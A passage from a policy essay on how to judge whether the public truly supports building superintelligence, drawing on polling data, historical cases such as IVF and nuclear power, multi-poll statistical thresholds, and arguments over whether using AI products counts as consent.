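votes on it, where the sum covers all the issues on the list. Someone who gives superintelligence an importance of 3 and healthcare an importance of 4 would spend 100 credits on 6 votes and 8 votes.

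Under this formula, someone who cared twice as much about both issues would cast the same votes. Quadratic surveys can therefore show how much a person cares about one issue compared with the others on the list, but not whether one person cares more than another. The votes also depend on which issues are listed. If the pollster added a third issue with an importance of 12, the same respondent's votes on superintelligence would fall from 6 to about 2, so the organisers would have to settle the list before the survey.

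In *Who Cares?*, Charlotte Cavaillé, Daniel Chen and Karine Van der Straeten tested the method on contested US policies. They compared quadratic answers with answers on ordinary agree-disagree scales, and checked both against behaviour such as donating to a campaign group. The quadratic answers better identified people who cared enough to act. On a scale, partisans can choose the most extreme answer on every issue, but a budget forces them to set priorities.

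David Quarfoot and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2017. They randomly assigned people to one kind of survey or the other and found that the quadratic version gave a clearer picture of the most strongly motivated respondents. A company that developed quadratic surveys designed the 2017 questionnaires, so the later study is more reliable evidence. Neither study asked about superintelligence, and in both, respondents knew that their answers wouldn't decide a policy.

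### AI in the 2026 midterms

Estimates of the share of Americans with AI on their minds in 2026 ranged from 1 to 69 percent, depending on the question. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* gives monthly readings. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) covers 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reports on an AP-NORC poll that asked registered voters about priorities for the next Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* gives results from NBC News's exit poll. Reuters and Ipsos polled people about calls to slow AI development.

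| Answer | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technology is the country's most important problem | Gallup, September | 1% |
| AI should be the top priority for Congress | Navigator Research, May | 1% |
| AI is one of my top two issues | The Argument, May–June | 6% |
| New AI laws should be a high priority | AP-NORC, October | About 40% |
| Data centres were a crucial or major factor in my vote | NBC News, November | 56% |
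| I have followed news of the calls for a slowdown | Reuters/Ipsos, September | 69% |

The lowest figures come from questions in which people weighed AI against every other problem. In the AP-NORC poll, voters could rate several issues as high priorities, and about eight in ten gave the cost of living that rating. The gap between the two September polls is the most informative, because it suggests most people had heard about the dispute over AI but almost nobody thought it was the country's biggest problem.

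Gallup has no separate category for AI, so its 1 percent is for "Advancement of computers/technology". Gallup might count an answer about AI taking people's jobs under unemployment instead. That would have made little difference in July, because the unemployment category was also at 1 percent.

Pew Research Center asked voters that month, in an open-ended question, which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss. The economy led with 29 percent, and AI wasn't listed (*As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center*, 2026). The accompanying chart includes only answers given by at least 4 percent of voters, so some people may have mentioned AI (*Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms*, 2026).

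In Punchbowl News' April survey of senior congressional staff, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6 percent thought AI or data centres would be among voters' three most important issues, while 93 percent named inflation.

Data centres had become a prominent issue by the election on 3 November. In the NBC News exit poll, 23 percent of voters called them crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. The American networks have traditionally shared an exit poll, so the two figures may come from the same poll.

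The staff may still have been right, because an issue can be a major factor without being anyone's first concern. When voters chose their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, according to CBS News (2026). Most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

There is some evidence that opposition to data centres changed votes. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. This fits the researchers' view that the issue helped Democrats, but some Democrats may have turned against data centres because their candidates did. Voters also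 approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that limited data centre construction.

Very little of this concerned superintelligence. In the August survey, 28 percent of people mentioned the environment when explaining their views on data centres, 15 percent mentioned their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of utilities. Only 13 percent expressed a general distrust of AI and its industry. A voter could worry about the local water supply and have no opinion on whether anyone should build superintelligence, so the exit polls can't measure how much superintelligence is on voters' minds.

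### A cap on strong opposition

One way to protect an intense minority would be to limit strong opposition. Suppose buy-in requires at least 60 percent support and no more than 25 percent strong opposition. A plan with 62 percent support, 30 percent strong opposition and 8 percent mild opposition would fail, while a plan with the same support but 12 percent strong opposition and 26 percent mild opposition would pass.

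A plan with 60 percent support can't have more than 40 percent opposition of any kind, so the cap matters only when strong opposition is between 25 and 40 percent. A proposal like the local data centre in Gallup's poll, which 48 percent strongly opposed, would fail the 60 percent threshold anyway. A small but passionate group, like the opponents of background checks, couldn't use the cap to block a plan unless it grew to more than a quarter of the population.

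The cap on strong opposition might well matter for superintelligence. The 30 percent who said "never" in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey would exceed it if they all counted as strongly opposed, but some of them may have had only a mild preference. Other people, who would accept superintelligence once it was proven safe, may strongly oppose building it now. The organisers would have to ask directly how strongly people feel.

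Opponents could also learn that only "strongly oppose" counts towards the cap. If they all chose it and nobody was undecided, a plan would need 75 percent support to pass, or 70 percent if the cap were 30 percent. Organisers should therefore choose a cap only if they would accept the level of support it would require if every opponent exaggerated.

### A minimum level of attention

The organisers could also refuse to count any result until enough people were thinking about the issue, because support that people express before paying attention may not last. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compared AI with the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that overturning it would be unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened.

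Gallup's question would be a poor basis for such a rule. Only four answers reached 10 percent in July 2026: the government, immigration, the economy in general and the cost of living. A 10 percent minimum would have disqualified every poll on healthcare, crime and guns, which Americans have debated for decades. A new war could also invalidate a previously valid result on superintelligence, even if nobody's opinion of superintelligence had changed.

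A minimum would also give opponents a reason to keep quiet. The ban stays in place until someone demonstrates buy-in, so opponents could block approval by keeping the subject out of the news, much as they can defeat a turnout quorum by staying home. Supporters would have to attract attention, and Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would do that. People might make poor judgments about superintelligence in the weeks after an AI disaster or a rival country's announcement of a breakthrough.

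A minimum level of awareness is more reasonable. The organisers could require that at least half of the public has heard of the specific proposal and can say roughly what it would permit. The 69 percent in the Reuters/Ipsos poll suggests that this is achievable. However, people can easily claim to follow the news, and those who have heard about a slowdown may not understand a plan to build superintelligence. If the test were a referendum, the campaign would probably raise awareness.

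### Feigned and organised intensity

The main objection to measuring intensity is that people can fake it or campaigners can produce it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) openly recommend raising the salience of AI to create demand for regulation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while extinction performed worst in every demographic group. A successful campaign could therefore produce strong opposition to superintelligence among people who were mainly worried about children using chatbots. AI companies could also pay for a campaign in favour of superintelligence.

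Organised campaigning is not a good reason to dismiss the result, however. People who share a concern usually need an organisation to make themselves heard, and losing one's job to superintelligence would be a sensible reason to oppose it. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that elites and institutions largely determine policy when the public isn't paying attention, so ignoring organised concern wouldn't leave the decision to a more authentic public. Campaigners also can't choose who answers a survey of a random sample, the way they can with petitions and letters to Congress. They have to persuade ordinary people, and the survey's organisers can ask those people to explain in their own words why they feel strongly.

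Faking is harder to rule out, because quadratic voting discourages it only if respondents care about the results on the other issues. If they know that the superintelligence result is the only one with consequences, they have no reason to save credits for healthcare. In the earlier example, all 100 people would then spend their whole budget on superintelligence and cast 10 votes each. The supporters would win by 600 votes to 400, the same 60 percent as in an ordinary vote.

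## How long support would have to last

A survey measures how many people support superintelligence, and how strongly, only at the time of the interviews. If 60 percent of the public approved of building it in March but only 45 percent did in September, few people would call that strong buy-in. To decide how long support has to last, organisers need to know roughly how much opinion normally changes, and why.

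### How much opinion usually moves

Collective opinion on most issues is fairly stable, even though individuals often give different answers from one interview to the next. In *The Rational Public* (1992), Page and Shapiro studied American policy preferences from the 1930s to 1990. Their collection included 1,128 questions that pollsters had asked at least twice in identical words. Opinion showed no significant change on 58 percent of those questions, and nearly half of the significant changes were smaller than 10 points.

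They treated a difference of about six points as the minimum for a real change. Barabas objects in *Reassessing Public Opinion Stability* that this ignores sample size and how evenly the answers were split. With two simple random samples of 1,500 people and opinion near 50 percent, a change of 3.6 points is statistically significant. Near 90 percent, 2.1 points is enough. The 58 percent figure therefore probably overstates how often opinion stayed the same. A five-point change would also matter a great deal to a buy-in test, since it could lower support from 62 to 57 percent.

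Opinion can also move because policy has moved. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed that people ask for more of a policy when they have less than they want, and stop asking once they get it. If P* is the level of policy the public prefers and P is the actual level, the demand for more is R = P* − P. Changes in demand then follow

ΔR = ΔP* − ΔP.

Wlezien tested this with annual surveys that asked Americans whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on defence and five social programmes. He measured demand for more spending as the percentage saying "too little" minus the percentage saying "too much". Between 1977 and 1991, demand for more defence spending fell about 2.7 points with each 1 percent real increase in defence appropriations, after he allowed for changes in how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union. The effect for social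 spending was only 0.18 points, and people responded to the total rather than to individual programmes. The defence result rests on just 15 years of data, and Wlezien expected the pattern only where a policy is clear and prominent.

A ban on superintelligence would be clear and prominent, and it would change the answers to polls that ask whether people want more or less AI development than they have. Suppose the typical person wants development at 3 on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (as fast as possible). While development is at 7, this person says AI is moving too fast. If a ban brings it down to 0, the same person says there should be more. Developers could present this as a surge of support for AI, although nobody has changed their mind about how much they want. Organisers can avoid the problem by asking about a fixed proposal instead.

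Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner's *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* applies the thermostatic model to partisan issues, but uses separate models for nonpartisan issues and for cultural shifts, where changing values produce long trends in one direction. If superintelligence became a partisan issue, support might rise and fall in response to each government's policies. If views of it changed as part of a cultural shift, an early majority would be more likely to grow.

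### In vitro fertilisation

Optimists about new technology often cite in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and transfer the embryo to the womb. In 1969, a Harris poll found that most Americans thought producing "test-tube babies" was against God's will. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born in England on 25 July 1978. Less than two weeks later, Gallup found that 60 percent of Americans favoured IVF and 28 percent opposed it. Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* presents this as a swift change from revulsion to approval, and predicts the same for human enhancement.

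Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* disputes that history and describes the public's first reaction as fascination and approval. The two polls can't settle the matter because their questions were different. Someone could think IVF was against God's will and still want it to be available to others. Gallup's question, as Kiefer describes it in *Gallup Brain*, also included a reason for each side, either that IVF was "not natural" or that it would let infertile couples have a child. The second reason is more concrete and sympathetic. Many Americans may have changed their minds when they saw a healthy baby, but nobody seems to have asked the same question before and after the birth.

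Australia has a better series, which began when IVF births were still new. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) compares 14 surveys that asked about IVF for infertile married couples. Approval was 77 percent in July 1981, fell by 8 points within a year and reached 86 percent in 2001. The researchers suggest that bad publicity about matters such as discarded embryos caused the fall. They link the rise to frequent media discussion and to the growing number of IVF births, which by then were nearly 2 percent of all births.

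Approval of that use did not extend to every other use. Between 1982 and 1993, support for letting couples donate spare embryos rose from 45 to 65 percent. But in 1993 only 30 percent approved of commercial surrogacy, and only 18 percent approved of single women having access to donor sperm, though that figure rose to 38 percent by 2000. A government that took the 77 percent approval in 1981 as lasting consent to IVF in general would have been wrong about several of its uses. Similarly, lasting support for using superintelligence in medical research might be weak evidence of support for using it in war.

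### Nuclear power and genetically modified food

US support for nuclear power has risen and fallen since the 1990s without stabilizing. The figures below are from Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*, except the 2016 figure, which is from the American Nuclear Society's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* (2023).

| Year | Americans who favour using nuclear energy |
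|---|---|
| 1994 | 57% |
| 2010 | 62% |
| 2016 | 44% |
| 2023 | 55% |
| 2025 | 61% |

Support for nuclear power took six years to fall by 18 points and another nine to recover. Supporters outnumbered opponents from 2004 to 2015, so a rule that required only this would have been met for over a decade before the majority turned against nuclear power in 2016.

Gallup points to cheap petrol in 2016 as the reason for the fall, rather than the Fukushima accident five years earlier. Americans have tended to like nuclear power more when oil is expensive. Gallup also suggests that inflation after 2021 helped support recover. These explanations are plausible but untested, though they show how support for a technology can depend on the price of something else.

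The Fukushima accident of March 2011 had a large but often brief effect on support for nuclear power outside Japan. An Ipsos poll across 24 countries found 38 percent in favour in April 2011. In its next poll, support was 45 percent and had risen in 21 of the countries, according to NS Energy. The US had the largest recovery, a net gain (support minus opposition) of 36 points. The 2011 results left no room for undecided answers, so this means US support rose by about 18 points, to 66 percent. In Japan, support fell further between the two polls. In GlobeScan's *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows* (2011), which covers interviews in 23 countries between July and September 2011, the firm's chairman called the accident's lack of impact on opinion in the US and Britain noteworthy.

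Earlier nuclear accidents had mixed effects on public support too. Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, review studies of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and the 1986 disaster at Chernobyl. Three Mile Island reinforced a decline in American support that had begun in the mid-1970s, while support in France and Sweden increased. After Chernobyl, opposition grew across Europe. Support then partly recovered but stayed below its earlier level.

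The same researchers found that people overestimate how much their opinions have changed. That casts doubt on polls such as the one in NucNet's *Public Opinion Influenced by Fukushima Daiichi Says Global Survey*, in which 66 percent of South Korean opponents of nuclear power said they had decided to oppose it because of Fukushima. Organisers who want to know whether support for superintelligence has lasted should repeat the original question rather than rely on people's memories of their earlier views.

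Genetically modified (GM) food never recovered in the same way. The Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, covered biotechnology seven times between 1991 and 2010, according to the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010). GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, reports in *Eurobarometer* that support for GM food trended downward from 1996 to 2010, when only 5 percent supported it strongly. Support rose temporarily between 1999 and 2002 in most EU countries, though not in Italy, France or the Netherlands (Scoop's *Research shows Euros more optimistic about biotech*). A test limited to those three years would have shown growing acceptance.

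The Commission's report (Gaskell, Stares and colleagues, 2010) traces Europe's loss of confidence in technology and regulation during the 1990s to scandals including BSE, or mad cow disease, and contaminated blood. Neither involved GM food, but people had apparently learned that officials could be wrong about safety, and they applied the lesson elsewhere. Pincock's *More Europeans back biotech* reports that by 2005 Europeans were warming to medical and industrial biotechnology but still rejected GM food in all but a few countries.

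Familiarity alone doesn't explain the contrast with IVF. Spanish farmers grew GM maize commercially, yet support for GM food in Spain fell sharply in the five years before 2010. The contrast probably has more to do with benefits: people could see what IVF did for infertile couples, while many Europeans saw no benefit to themselves from GM food. Superintelligence could follow either course, so a waiting period has to be long enough to show whether support survives bad news, including news about something else. A few months would be too short, and even ten years would not have revealed that American support for nuclear power was about to fall.

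### Rules that require people to agree twice

Some constitutions already require support to last. In Nevada, a constitutional amendment proposed by citizens must win a majority at two successive general elections, two years apart. In 2022, about 53 percent of voters approved an amendment to introduce open primaries and ranked-choice voting. In 2024, about 47 percent did, so it failed. If one election had been enough, the amendment would have become part of the constitution.

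The reversal doesn't prove that many people changed their minds. Turnout is higher in presidential years, so the 2024 electorate included people who had not voted in 2022, and opponents had two more years to campaign. This hardly matters for judging support for superintelligence, since support that depends on who votes is not very strong either. A 60 percent threshold would also have stopped the amendment, already in 2022, so a higher threshold and a longer duration can partly replace each other. If support tends to swing by six points between votes, a proposal with 57 percent support will usually keep its majority, while one with 53 percent may not.

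Sweden amends its fundamental laws through two identical votes in parliament, with a general election between them. The proposal must normally reach the chamber at least nine months before the election. Parliament must also hold a referendum alongside the election if enough members ask for it, and voters can then reject the change.

The Swedish arrangement gives voters a chance to replace the legislators who approved a change. But most people choose a party for its policies on the economy, crime or healthcare, so a government could win the election and then confirm a decision on superintelligence that most of its own voters disliked. American voters in 2026 ranked AI far below the cost of living, so an election between two votes in Congress would have had the same weakness. Nevada's method is the better model for buy-in because it measures support for the proposal itself.

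The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman addressed a related question in *We the People: Foundations* (1991), where he used three criteria to judge when a political movement has earned the right to speak for the American people, as opposed to winning an ordinary election.

- Depth. Supporters have thought about the proposal seriously, as they would about an important decision in their own lives.
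- Breadth. Enough of the public supports it.
- Decisiveness. The proposal would beat each plausible alternative in a head-to-head choice.

The most useful addition to a buy-in test is decisiveness, meaning that support holds when the alternative changes. Building superintelligence might beat a permanent ban but lose to a ten-year delay, or to a plan to build only weaker systems. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a ban fell from 63 to 21 percent when the alternative changed, which shows how misleading a single comparison can be.

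Ackerman also proposed a new way to amend the US Constitution. A re-elected president would propose a change, which would need approval from two thirds of Congress and then from voters at each of the next two presidential elections. The four years between those elections would give opponents time to organise, and supporters would have to win over many people who were not paying attention the first time. With superintelligence, a four-year wait would also be a long delay to any medical benefits.

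### Six polls in a row

Polls cost much less than elections, so organisers could ask for several favourable results in a row. Suppose each poll has a simple random sample of 2,000 people, true support stays constant, and a poll passes if more than 50 percent of the sample says yes. If true support is 52 percent, the standard error is about 1.1 points, and a single poll has about a 96.3 percent chance of passing. Six independent polls have about an 80 percent chance of all passing (0.963 to the sixth power).

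| True support | One poll passes | Six in a row pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.6% |
| 51% | 81% | 29% |
| 52% | 96% | 80% |
| 53% | 99.6% | 98% |

Requiring six passes almost always stops a proposal that exactly half the public supports, but one in five proposals with 52 percent support will also fail by chance.

Requiring six passes in a row gives less protection if supporters can keep trying. At 50 percent support, each poll is like a fair coin toss, and it takes 126 tosses on average to get six heads in a row. An organisation that polled every month would therefore succeed after about ten and a half years on average, and could succeed sooner by luck. The rules should fix the dates of all six polls in advance and require a gap of several years after a failure, as the rules for Northern Ireland's border polls do.

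Averaging the results uses more of the information in the polls than counting how many pass. If the average of the six polls must exceed 51 percent, a proposal with 50 percent support has a 1.4 percent chance of passing, about the same as when counting passes. A proposal with 52 percent support has a nearly 99 percent chance, up from 80 percent. But an average can hide a decline. Results of 58, 56, 54, 50, 47 and 45 percent average almost 52, enough to pass, although support has fallen below half. Organisers could prevent this by also requiring the last two polls, taken together, to show a majority.

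All these calculations assume that the polls err independently, but a series normally uses the same question, the same methods and often the same polling firm, so the polls share errors. If the question overstates support by two points every time, a proposal with 50 percent support will appear to have 52 percent. Its chance of passing six times in a row is then 80 percent rather than 1.6 percent.

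Organisers won't know the size or direction of the shared error. Suppose it is equally likely to help or hurt the proposal, and has a standard deviation of two points. A proposal with exactly half the public behind it would then have about a one in four chance of passing all six polls. More polls by the same firm would do little to reduce that chance, because each would repeat the error. Organisers could vary the wording and use firms that recruit their samples differently, or they could raise the threshold to allow for the error that remains.

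The number of polls also doesn't determine how long a period they cover. Six polls span five months if they are monthly and five years if they are annual. Both series have the same chance of passing if opinion is constant, but only the annual one could detect a decline as slow as the one in American support for nuclear power.

### What the AI series show so far

Americans' concern about AI rose sharply within eight months, then barely changed for almost two years. Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022. It reached 52 percent by August 2023, and was 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in June 2025.

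Public interest in chatbots grew rapidly during the months of the jump, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, though the series can't show that this caused the jump. A test with readings in 2021 and 2022 would have found opinion stable just before it shifted by 14 points, and one that began in 2023 would have found it stable for two years. Measuring a trend also requires careful question design. The questionnaire for Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 173* (2025), for example, rotates the order of "more excited" and "more concerned" so that neither answer benefits from always coming first.

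Opinion can change even faster on a concrete proposal. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI in February–March 2026 and again in June–July.

| Answer | February–March | June–July |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in my area | 49% | 61% |
| Strongly oppose them | 31% | 44% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42% | 39% |

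Opposition to data centres rose by 12 points in about four months, with a margin of error of roughly 5 points. More than 90 percent of the respondents took part in both rounds, and opposition rose by about the same amount among them, so a different mix of respondents can't explain the rise. Opposition grew by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. The changes in the last two rows were within the margin of error.

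People became much more hostile to a particular AI project without becoming more pessimistic about AI in general. So stable concern about AI would be poor evidence of stable support for building superintelligence. Neither Pew's question nor Annenberg's mentions superintelligence, so anyone who wants to track support for it before developers are ready to build should start asking about it now, using the same wording each time.

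### Support for something that does not exist yet

Even a long series of polls would measure what people think of a technology they have only imagined. In *The Good Society*, the sociologist Lane Kenworthy similarly argues that Americans can form a better opinion of a public insurance programme once it is in place, and that they tend to like it if it works well and has no major side effects. On this view, opposition beforehand is a weak guide to opinion afterwards, which supports the optimists' reading of IVF.

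But early support can be just as unreliable. People who approve of superintelligence may be picturing a scientific assistant, but the real system might put them out of work or make decisions they can't understand. People may also support a technology in general but oppose it near their homes. In March 2026, Gallup found that 46 percent of Americans wanted more emphasis on nuclear power and only 25 percent wanted less, yet 53 percent opposed building a nuclear plant in their own area.

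The first real case can decide whether public support lasts. *A Baby Named Louise*, a history of the 1978 debate over IVF, quotes Louise Brown's autobiography, in which she wonders what would have happened to IVF if she had been born with a disability. The history also reports that doctors carried out more than 60 tests in her first days to reassure sceptics. If the tests had found a serious problem, governments could have stopped further treatments, and the harm would have been limited to a small number of families.

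With superintelligence, the public may not get that second chance. Even if no system escaped human control, people could withdraw their support too late. Suppose pollsters measure support every three months and the government needs six months to reimpose a ban. Development could then continue for up to nine months after the public stopped supporting it. If developers can go from approval to a working superintelligence in six months, withdrawing support would not stop them from building it.

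When a step is harder to undo, lasting support beforehand matters more than the right to change course later, so the waiting period should be longer. A single favourable result might justify closely supervised research that a government could stop at any time, provided the permission expired after a year or two unless the public renewed it. Permission to build superintelligence itself should require at least two public approvals of the same proposal two years apart, as Nevada requires for a constitutional amendment, and regular polls in between.

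The final approval should come as late as possible, when people can judge the results of the research and the system that developers intend to build. If the design or the safeguards changed substantially after the first approval, the two years would have to start again. Otherwise developers could win support for a cautious plan and use that support for a riskier one.

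## Whether using AI products counts as consent

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Someone could argue that these people have already agreed to superintelligence by using AI, which would make two approvals and years of polling unnecessary.

The argument that use counts as consent depends on revealed preference, the economists' idea that people's choices are better evidence of what they want than their words. Answering a survey requires no sacrifice and changes nothing, whereas someone who uses a chatbot every day gives up time, personal data and sometimes money, and would presumably stop if it weren't worth it. If the same person tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast, their daily use may be better evidence of what they want. Chatbots also improve because companies keep building more powerful models, so people who want the product have arguably accepted the development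 behind it.

The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm a16z backs technology companies, has made part of this argument. StationLM's *The a16z Show*, a summary of the firm's podcast, quotes him saying that American voters in polls are "all in a total panic" about AI, and then contrasting the polls with people's "revealed preferences". His claim is about which evidence of opinion to believe, and it concerns AI in general. In *Objection 1*, the journalist Sigal Samuel (2024) rejects the stronger claim that using AI proves consent to what the companies are doing, which she attributes only to "some". OpenAI seems to want more than use. Its *Our principles* lists democratic decisions about AI in addition to access for everyone, which would be redundant if access produced consent.

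### What counts as use

How many Americans have "consented" by using AI depends on how use is measured. A Gallup and Telescope poll, reported in Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025), counted any product that contains AI, such as a navigation app. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) covers chatbots. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* reports polling by Ipsos and the research organisation Epoch AI. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses card payments by 174 million consumers.

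| Measure of use | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used a product containing AI in the past week | Axios | 99% |
| Have ever used a major AI tool | Rutgers | 72% |
| Use chatbots | Pew Research Center | About 50% |
| Use AI every day | Rutgers | 27% |
| Use AI at least six days a week | Edelman | 19% |
| Pay for a major AI service | Egan and colleagues | 2.9% |

Only the first two measures would clear a 60 percent threshold. Nearly two thirds of Americans didn't realise they were using AI when they used the products in the first row, so their use can't have expressed a view of AI. The 1.2 billion users worldwide are about one person in seven.

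Only the last row involves paying money. Nearly all paying customers spend $30 a month or less, and the share who stay for a year ranges from 20 to 45 percent across the major providers. People may value AI more than their spending suggests, since Egan and colleagues expect competition to give consumers much of the benefit cheaply. But free use mainly shows that people will give a few minutes and some personal data to use a chatbot, which is weak evidence against their stated fear of catastrophe.

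### From today's chatbot to a future system

A choice reveals a preference only between the available options. Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot isn't deciding whether anyone should build superintelligence. Samuel argues that even real consent to one AI system wouldn't extend to the larger project.

Many users distinguish between helpful tools and systems that take decisions away from people. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten adults would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Since 72 percent had used a major AI tool, at least 62 percent of adults had used one but would not let AI alone decide, for example, who gets parole.

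Students can use AI more while believing it has a high chance of causing catastrophe. *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) found that use grew between 2023 and 2024, and that students tended to rate AI's current benefits as neutral or positive. On average they put the probability of catastrophic consequences at 46.7 percent, though answers clustered around 21 and 61 percent. These views are compatible because one is about current AI and the other is about future AI, though the researchers suspected cognitive dissonance.

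Supporters of the view that using AI products counts as consent can reasonably reply that customers switch providers more often around major model releases, as Egan and colleagues found, which suggests that they want more capable AI. If superintelligence arrives as a series of upgrades and people welcome each one, it will be hard to say when they withheld their consent.

People can accept every small step and still, if asked, reject where the steps lead. Adoption also comes too late to serve as evidence of consent, because nobody can use superintelligence until the ban has ended and a developer has built it.

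### Whether users could refuse

John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that people who use a country's territory, even just by travelling on its roads, tacitly consent to obey its government. By analogy, using a chatbot might count as tacit consent to the industry that makes it.

Locke's limits on tacit consent weaken the argument that using AI products counts as consent to superintelligence. He thought tacit consent obliged people to obey a government only while they owned land or spent time in its territory, and that they became permanent members of a society only through an express promise. By that standard, using a chatbot could commit someone to the provider's terms until they stopped using it. Superintelligence might change everyone's life permanently, so accepting it seems closer to joining a society permanently, which Locke thought required an express promise.

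David Hume disputed Locke's theory in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages has no free choice to leave his country, so staying doesn't show consent. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who doesn't accept the captain's authority by staying on board if his only alternative is to jump into the sea. Hume also thought a person could consent implicitly only if he believed the matter depended on his choice.

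Some people have little choice about using AI. According to Rutgers, 44 percent of employed adults use it for work and 31 percent say their job requires it. If everyone whose job requires AI does use it, about seven in ten people who use AI at work are required to.

Default settings also lead people to use AI products they didn't choose. PYMNTS's *Data Shows Consumers Are Locking in Their AI Habits Early* (2026) notes that phone owners often use whichever assistant the operating system offers. It attributes Google Assistant's wide reach to its years as the default on Android phones. When Google replaces that assistant with its Gemini chatbot, many people will become Gemini users without changing what they do.

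Even so, mandates and defaults can't explain most adoption, since 68 percent of adults use AI for personal purposes. Most of them could stop tomorrow without losing much, so as users they are much freer than Hume's passenger.

People who use AI products wouldn't be protected from superintelligence if they gave up chatbots. The 28 percent of adults who have never used a major AI tool would face the same risks as daily users. If using AI counted as consent to superintelligence, avoiding it should count as refusal, but nobody proposes to exempt those who avoid it from the consequences.

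### Why people use products they wish did not exist

One person who stops using AI has almost no effect on what companies build. Suppose a woman would pay $10,000 to prevent superintelligence, and cancelling her chatbot account would lower the chance of it by one in a billion. Cancelling is then worth a thousandth of a cent to her, less than one useful answer from the chatbot. Mancur Olson described the general problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). As a group grows, each member's share of a collective benefit shrinks, so members have more reason to leave the effort to others.

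Sometimes other people's use makes refusing worse than useless, because it harms the person who refuses. Let n be the share of someone's peers who use a product, and let life without the product have a value of 0. Using it is worth bn − k, where b is the benefit of having peers there and k is the personal cost, such as lost time. Not using it is worth −cn, where c is the cost of being left out. The person starts using the product when

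n > k/(b + c).

Once everyone uses it, the person is trapped if

b < k < b + c,

because using the product is better than abstaining but worse than a world without it. If b is $20, c is $40 and k is $30, the person joins when half their peers have joined. With everyone on board, using the product is worth −$10 and abstaining is worth −$40. This person would want $30 to quit alone, but would pay $10 for everyone to quit.

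*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) found that pattern in an experiment with more than 1,000 US college students. The researchers asked students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They said they would later pick a random offer, which a student would receive only if their earlier answers implied they would accept it. A student who exaggerated could therefore miss an offer worth taking. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) explains the experiment for policymakers.

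They then asked how much students would want to be paid to quit if the other participants at their university were also asked to quit. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants on campus, including themselves, deactivate.

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
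| Average payment users wanted if others were asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Users who put a negative value on the platform's existence | 60% | 46% |
| Non-users who would pay for everyone to quit | 83% | 56% |

The third row shows that the average user would pay to be rid of TikTok, although the first row alone would suggest that students were glad to have it. Among users who would pay to be rid of their platform, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, cited by 40 percent on TikTok and 76 percent on Instagram.

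The share of users in the trap is less certain. When asked directly, 57 percent of Instagram users and 33 percent of TikTok users preferred a world without the platform, which reverses the other measure, where TikTok looked worse. Four weeks without an app on one campus also differs from a world in which it never existed. But students weren't simply hostile to apps, since only 5 percent wanted a world without Maps, included for comparison.

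*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) models the same kind of lock-in for AI. It draws on the economist Brian Arthur's argument that an inferior product, once widely adopted, can be more useful to each person than a better alternative. A theoretical model can't establish how many chatbot users are trapped. To find out, researchers could repeat the campus experiment with chatbots, comparing how much students would need to be paid to give them up alone with how much they would pay to have the whole class give them up.

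The results would probably depend on the task. Students graded against each other, or applicants competing for a job, may need AI to keep up with rivals who use it, but someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe doesn't put their neighbours at a disadvantage.

### Consumers and citizens

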